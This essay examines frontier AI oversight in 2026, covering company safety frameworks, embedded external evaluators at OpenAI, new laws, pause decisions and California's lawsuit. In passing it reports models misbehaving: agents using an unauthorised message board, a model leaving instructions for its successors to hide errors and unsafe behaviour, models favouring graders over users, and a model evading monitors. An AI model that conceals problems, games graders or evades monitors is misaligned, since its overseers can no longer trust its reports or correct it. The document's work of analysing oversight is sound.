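OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who then decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees them. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse those leaders' decisions.

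This power is considerable, but the committee can use it only if it knows something is wrong. In June, on-call staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and let the evaluation continue. A board committee will normally hear about a decision like that only if somebody reports it, and the staff who made it had no reason to think it was worth reporting.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared these decisions with the chief executive, received staff reports of possible breaches, and had to tell the board about serious ones. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's directors. The Trust must approve decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, which is a good extra check because almost any developer could argue that its competitors are just as dangerous.

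Electing directors is a slow remedy, though. If executives make a bad decision about a model, it would take the Trust some months to replace the directors who oversee them.

### How much the written policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI. Their 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, were divided into four equally weighted groups. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

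The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Median of the 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provision of any company on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

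The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion. It would score 75% in governance, so most developers could improve a great deal there by borrowing from one another. It would score only 28% in analysing and evaluating risks, where copying would not help much because either good methods do not exist yet or no company has adopted them.

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

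The study has major limitations, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, so a company will score badly if it does good work but writes little about it, and well if it makes promises it does not keep. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Companies also get credit under the criteria for having a threshold, even one that is far too high.

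Small differences between scores mean little. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted things like safety research. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

A score of 34% does not mean that a company controls a third of its risk. The finding about acceptable risk is the most useful one for holding developers to their commitments, because outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" if the company never defined the term.

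### What outside assessors could do before November 2026

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, usually shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved what they published, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers cannot tell whether the team changed anything of substance.

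Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate what an attacker could achieve, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release is not enough, since it could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and an assessor cannot learn about those by questioning a model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access.

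On-site access is not enough by itself. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, spread over three visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

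### The agreements of November 2026

After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

| Assessor | Main question | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
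| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
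| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about bad behaviour during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition |

The four arrangements differ widely in independence. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training, and thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR wanted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

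Transluce, a non-profit, has published the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment and controls the content of its report, but OpenAI must approve its staff and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found that an internal model deceives people far more than any released one, the public would not learn this from its report.

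The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, though, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This may prove to be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can get a decision changed and has until now relied heavily on what the company tells it.

### The four claims that Apollo will test

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI has already published one example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo and OpenAI have divided the question into four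 claims:

- **Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.** Apollo can look for tasks in which a model earned a higher score by hiding something. Its earlier work with OpenAI gives reason for doubt, since it found that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues.
- **Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.** If Apollo finds none, the model may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the tests.
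- **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Apollo needs records of real work to check this, and the records will cover only what OpenAI stored.
- **The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Here Apollo has to show that a monitor would notice a plan, including one that the model phrased obscurely or left partly unwritten.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught most attempts. The fourth claim most needs outside scrutiny, since GPT-6.2 Astra has become better at evading such monitors in some tests.

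Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, because an attacker could exploit it, but harder to justify for evidence that a monitor does not work if the company could release the monitored model before that evidence is published.

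The rule about conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers might not learn what information is missing.

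### Is this employee-level access?

thezvi welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and considers the four organisations good choices. But he argues that they plainly fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

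Transluce agrees about the level of access, and describes its own as "not comparable" to an employee's. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. thezvi notes that OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, he expects them to make other employees more careful about what they tell the assessors.

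The restriction on interviews could keep assessors from learning about problems that employees know about. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 employees know about a problem. An assessor who interviewed 30 employees at random would have about a 46% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If the company chose the 30, the chance could be zero, and interviewing more people the company chose might not raise it. Management would also know about the conversation when an employee wanted to report something about management.

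OpenAI has replied to some of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work on frontier models, said the company is sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, where these matter most for assessing safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. These are fair points about a first attempt, and Apollo also called the pilot a first step, but they do not explain why Altman promised more in September.

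By early December, Apollo itself had joined the argument. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, a safety research group, thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. A member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by an Arabic news site, replied that the part in question is the complete training history of a frontier model.

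Both descriptions could be accurate. The full history of one model would be good evidence for the claim about training incentives, where Apollo needs depth more than breadth, but poor evidence that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That second claim covers several models and what they did after training. If the access stays this narrow, Apollo may have to answer the third question by saying that it could not tell. The agreement allows it to publish that answer, which the 2025 terms did not guarantee.

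### What the law requires

Developers have accepted most of these checks voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement the company signed in September. The binding duties come from the EU and individual American states.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum fine |
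|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
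| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

The EU's code of practice is not a law, but a developer that does not sign it must show some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest defence and could expect questions from the AI Office, though it would not automatically have broken the law.

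Of these laws, California's rule on internal use comes closest to addressing the dangers of 2026. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of such risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public does not see these summaries, and they give the state only the developer's conclusions. An official who receives "we assess the risk as low" would therefore have as little evidence for judging that claim as any other reader.

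Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes existing promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to pause at a specific test score than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The EU code is less exposed to this problem because it prescribes much of what a framework has to contain.

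Stelling and colleagues observe that, without audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with good practices and a thin framework from one that ignores its detailed framework. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers. How much these audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses the auditor, which employees the auditor can interview and who sees the unredacted report, which are questions that the OpenAI pilots have already raised.

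Pressure for more legislation has continued since October. In November, METR published a study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the study raised concern about how close the leading companies are to automating the development of more powerful models. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation of such automation. This outside assessment reached lawmakers and the public before it had any visible effect on a company's decisions.

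### What prompted each decision?

Most of the best-documented pauses, delays and restrictions of 2026 are OpenAI's. In the table, "assessment" means a company acted on its own tests or forecasts, and "incident" means it acted after something had already gone wrong, not counting test results.

| When | Decision | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI withdraws its long-running model from staff | Incident |
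| July | OpenAI stops frontier models from running code where they might reach the internet | Incident |
| August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | Assessment |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run | Both |
| September | OpenAI limits Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group | Assessment |
| September | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Incident |
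| September | OpenAI drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Assessment |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards | Assessment |
| December | Anthropic delays its next frontier pretraining run until at least January | Unclear, though Anthropic says no incident prompted it |
| December | Anthropic makes newly trained frontier models wait 14 days before internal research use | Unclear |

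The number of rows in this table means little, because companies choose which decisions to announce and assessments that end in an ordinary release don't appear. The kinds of decision are more informative. Assessments mostly changed who could use a model and with which safeguards, while incidents stopped work altogether. OpenAI had policies for testing dangerous models in isolation before July, but it halted the research that depended on that isolation only in response to an attack on another company.

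This happens because a test result is an estimate. People who want to continue can usually find a reasonable objection to an estimate, but they can't argue in the same way with a break-in at Hugging Face. Staged assessment was supposed to prevent this situation.

GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that an assessment can change an important decision. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its main product because of how the model behaved in internal tests. The evidence is weaker because the decision came within days of the September halt, when the company was under intense pressure to look careful, and because OpenAI has not published the results that would show how bad the model was. GPT-6.2 is weaker evidence still, since its ratings did not stop the launch. OpenAI did apply what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and thezvi gives it credit for admitting how high it had rated the model, but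 he doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

No public account attributes any decision in the table to an outside assessor. That may change when the embedded teams report, but they will mostly study models and training runs that OpenAI has already approved.

Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles annawang's proposal. The wait is one of the few measures in the table that will apply to every new frontier model, regardless of test results. Its value will depend on what staff do during that time and whether they can extend it.

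### The pledge that Anthropic removed

These decisions show companies becoming more cautious in practice, but the year's main change to a written policy made it less cautious. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its models' dangerous capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever other developers did. Version 3 removed that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

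Anthropic gave several reasons. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Governments had not introduced the rules that Anthropic once hoped its policy would encourage. The company had also concluded that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards planned for the most capable models, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers.

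The first reason is correct if a pause would merely hand Anthropic's customers to a developer with weaker protections. But at most one developer can have a significant lead at any time. If three companies with equally dangerous models all adopted Anthropic's new condition, none of them would have to pause, however worried all three were. Each company would also judge for itself whether it was ahead.

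A promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue, because at other times it may well stop without one. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, which suggests that it is still willing to slow down, and OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days without any comparable pledge. Both companies decided when to act and on what terms. In February, outsiders lost the ability to say in advance that a particular result would oblige Anthropic to stop, and to point to the broken promise if it did not.

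### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. A list of 80 could include anything from an attack on another company to an agent that opened the wrong file, and a developer that monitors its models closely will record more incidents than one that barely monitors them. If courts and newspapers treat a long list as proof of negligence, companies will have a reason to record fewer incidents.

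If the state can prove its claim about culture, however, it would undermine much more than OpenAI's record in one summer, because nearly every check inside the company, from the on-call engineer to the Safety Advisory Group, relies on people being willing to stop work that their colleagues want to continue. The lawsuit may also produce evidence that no assessor has been able to get, because each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. Those could include the Slack messages that OpenAI has withheld from all four of its embedded teams.
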